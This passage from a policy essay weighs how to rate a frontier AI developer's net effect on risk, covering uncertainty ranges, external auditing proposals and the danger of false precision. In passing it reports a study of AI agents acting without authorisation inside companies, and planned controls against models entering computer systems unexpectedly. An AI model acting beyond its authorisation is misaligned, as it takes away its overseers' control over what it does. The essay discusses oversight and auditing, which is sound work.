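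Better data on AI research would reduce only part of the uncertainty in A. Suppose A's range comes from an estimate that the developer brings the frontier forward by one to eight months, and that each lost month adds 0.1 to 0.4 points of risk. If the rater established that the true figure was four months, A would still run from 0.4 to 1.6 and N from −3.1 to +0.9. A figure below 1.75 months would settle the sign of N, since A would be below 0.7 even at 0.4 points a month. Above that, the rater would also need a better estimate of how much risk a lost month adds, and no developer's records would provide one.

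The extremes of N are less likely than values near the middle, because all three terms would have to be at the ends of their ranges at once. If the three terms were independent and every value within each range were equally likely, N would have about a 36% chance of being positive. The terms are probably not independent, however. A rival that can quickly match the developer's capabilities makes A smaller, but it may be able to do so because it neglects safety, which would make O more negative.

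### Who could get the data

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using non-public information. Auditors would see how a company trains its models and divides its computing power, interview its staff, and examine models that it uses only internally. This access would help a rater estimate O and a developer's own research speed.

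The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. It does not cover a company's effects on its rivals. Information security comes closest, since a rival that stole a model could catch up faster, but an auditor could find a company's security perfect without asking whether its products had pushed competitors to hurry.

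Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI in general and want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, even a well-designed audit would leave a rater partly dependent on what the company says.

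A less ambitious form of auditing is due sooner. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to announce by then how they would introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The published terms concern the companies' own models and do not mention effects on rivals.

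Either scheme could be extended to several developers. An auditor who worked for all of them could compare their research speeds and trace a safety method from one to another, while keeping each company's secrets from the rest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a precedent for such access when they took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That study was about AI agents acting without authorisation inside the companies. Companies may be less willing to share data on how fast they are improving their models, because that data has more commercial value. Developers outside the six, including the Chinese companies and Mistral, would also have to take part, or the auditor would still be guessing about some of the rivals.

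### Would the numbers be falsely precise?

The main objection to an impact rating is that it would make guesses look like measurements. Even the basic units are doubtful. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. If he is right, "six months of progress" may not be a fixed amount of capability, and multiplying it by a fixed amount of risk per month would add to the error.

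A rater could reply by keeping O, A and S separate, publishing a range for each and stating which alternative world it used for comparison. Readers could then see that a developer has relatively safe systems and may also be speeding up the field. Someone who thinks a lost month matters little could substitute their own figure. Stating the alternative would also separate questions about a company's conduct from questions about its existence.

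This reply is convincing only if the ranges are wide enough. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up starts at 1.5, but some other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave a figure as low as 1.1, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The interval covers the uncertainty within one method but not the choice between methods, so a rater who copied it into the calculation would be overconfident. The range for the value of a month would be even less reliable, because it would come from experts' opinions.

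Journalists would also be tempted to take the middle of each range and rank the companies. In the example, the midpoint of N is −0.45, so they could report that the developer makes the world safer, even though it might be raising risk by 2.5 points. To prevent this, the rater could leave out midpoints and an overall ranking, and say whether a developer raises or lowers risk only when the whole range is on one side of zero. Most verdicts would probably be "unknown" at first. Such a rating would help little in choosing between companies, but auditors could see from it that they should start with how quickly rivals could catch up.
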